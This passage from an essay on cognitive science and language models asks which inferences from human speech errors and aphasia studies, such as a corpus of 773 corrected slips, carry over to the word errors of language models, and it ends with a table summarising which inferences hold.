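After excluding these causes, researchers still need to know which wrong words to expect if meaning has no parts. As a starting point, Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, collected 773 slips from recorded human conversations in which the speaker said one word and then replaced it, as in "the Soviet military, of the Soviet government". The correction shows what the speaker meant to say. About 85% of the slips involved the choice of word or its meaning, rather than grammar or sound.

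For each slip, they treated all 14,116 words in their vocabulary as candidates and asked what distinguished the one that came out. They measured four things:

1. How common the candidate is.
2. How predictable it is from the words before the slip, according to a small GPT-2 model that they had trained on conversations.
3. How far it is in meaning from the intended word, using vectors learned from text.
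4. How far it is in sound from the intended word.

They added noise to the intended word's meaning and sound, partly because a speaker may be unsure of both. All four measures mattered, and the wrong word tended to be common, predictable, and close to the intended word in both meaning and sound.

Candidates that fitted the words after the slip were less likely to be produced by mistake, which is the opposite of the effect of the words before it. In the Soviet example, the words after the slip fit "government" better than "military". Upadhye and Futrell suggest that speakers plan ahead, and that a slip occurs when the plan doesn't constrain the current word enough.

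Selection may explain some of this result. The collection includes only slips that speakers corrected, and speakers may not correct a wrong word that suits the rest of the sentence. The effect is also small. Adding the best measure of fit with later words raised the log-likelihood by 20.7 over 773 slips, which makes each outcome only about 3% more likely on average.

The first four measures would make a good baseline for a model's errors, with spelling in place of sound:

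$$P(\text{error}=w)\propto \exp\big(b_1\log f_w+b_2\log p_w-b_3 d_w-b_4 g_w\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the word's frequency, $p_w$ its predictability, $d_w$ its distance in meaning from the right word and $g_w$ its distance in spelling. Researchers would estimate the weights $b_1$ to $b_4$ from one set of errors and test them on another. The probability that the model gives to "lion" when it gets the same question without the picture is a better measure of predictability than the probability after it sees the cat, which already includes the error.

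A feature account would have to improve on this baseline. Researchers could add a term for whether the wrong word changes a property that the language model has also changed in other items, and see whether the term helps predict new errors. Upadhye and Futrell didn't run a test like this. They measured meaning as distance in a space learned from text, so the human slips they analysed are compatible with the similarity view.

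The effect of later words doesn't carry over in the same form. Picture naming involves no later words. In longer texts, a person has often planned the rest of the sentence before the slip, whereas a model writes the rest after it. If the model has written "military" by mistake, it will probably continue in a way that suits that word. Some models do plan ahead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its rhymes, but researchers would have to find the plan inside the model because the finished text doesn't preserve it.

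Comparing wrong words with the right ones can also mislead for a statistical reason. Goldrick and Rapp repeat a warning from the aphasia researcher Lyndsey Nickels about studies in which the wrong words were used more frequently in the language than the right ones. People fail most often on rare words, and almost any word picked at random is more common than a rare one, so even random errors would tend to show this pattern. The same would be true of a model that fails most often on rare names. Upadhye and Futrell largely avoid this problem by comparing each wrong word with the whole vocabulary.

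### Learning from people who make the same mistakes

When two people make similar errors, psycholinguists often infer that they have a similar fault. This inference is risky even for people, since KE and PW both made mainly semantic errors but for different reasons. It is much riskier for models, because they learn from text that people wrote.

Suppose that 20% of the captions under pictures of alligators say "crocodile". Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually appeared, so its average penalty on these pictures is

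$$-0.8\,\log P(\text{alligator})-0.2\,\log P(\text{crocodile})$$

If these are the only two options, the penalty is smallest when the model gives "alligator" 80% and "crocodile" 20%. A perfectly trained model that samples its answers will therefore call one alligator in five a crocodile. It will mix up the two animals as people do, even though nothing has gone wrong in it, so we can't tell from its answers how it represents reptiles. The people who wrote the captions may not have made a slip either, since many of them probably couldn't tell the two animals apart.

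Even text that contains no mistakes can also make a model's errors resemble human errors. People think of cats and dogs as similar, so they write about them in similar sentences, and the model learns similar vectors for the two words. This could produce the picture-by-picture correlations between damaged models and patients, even if a damaged model and an injured brain produce errors for quite different reasons.

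Slips of the tongue are a slightly better basis for comparison than confusions of fact, because writers usually remove slips before anyone else sees the text. A model that made the same slips as people probably wouldn't have copied them one by one, though it could still have learned the similarities that cause them. Researchers could get even better evidence by teaching a model made-up names for invented animals, with properties chosen in advance, and seeing which animals it confuses. Nobody has written about these animals or mixed them up, so any pattern would have to come from their properties or from the way the model learns.

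The main inferences from human research fare as follows:

| Inference | Human support | Status for models |
|---|---|---|
| Similar errors in every task point to damaged meaning | Strong (KE) | Carries over with changes: the tasks must share a representation, and the model must once have known the word |
| Errors in only one kind of output point to a retrieval fault | Strong (RGB, HW) | Carries over with changes: answer formats or languages replace speech and writing |
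| A related word after a retrieval fault shows that meanings have features | Weak, because links between concepts would do the same | Fails |
| Interference from related words shows competition for selection | Disputed | Fails for probabilities; log odds against a neutral word can still show interference |
| Common, predictable and similar words intrude most | Good (773 corrected slips) | Carries over as a baseline, without the effect of later words |
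| Errors that resemble their targets more than shuffled pairs do show an effect of similarity | Good (PW's shared sounds) | Carries over |
| Similar errors show a shared mechanism | Weak (KE and PW) | Fails, because models learn from human text |
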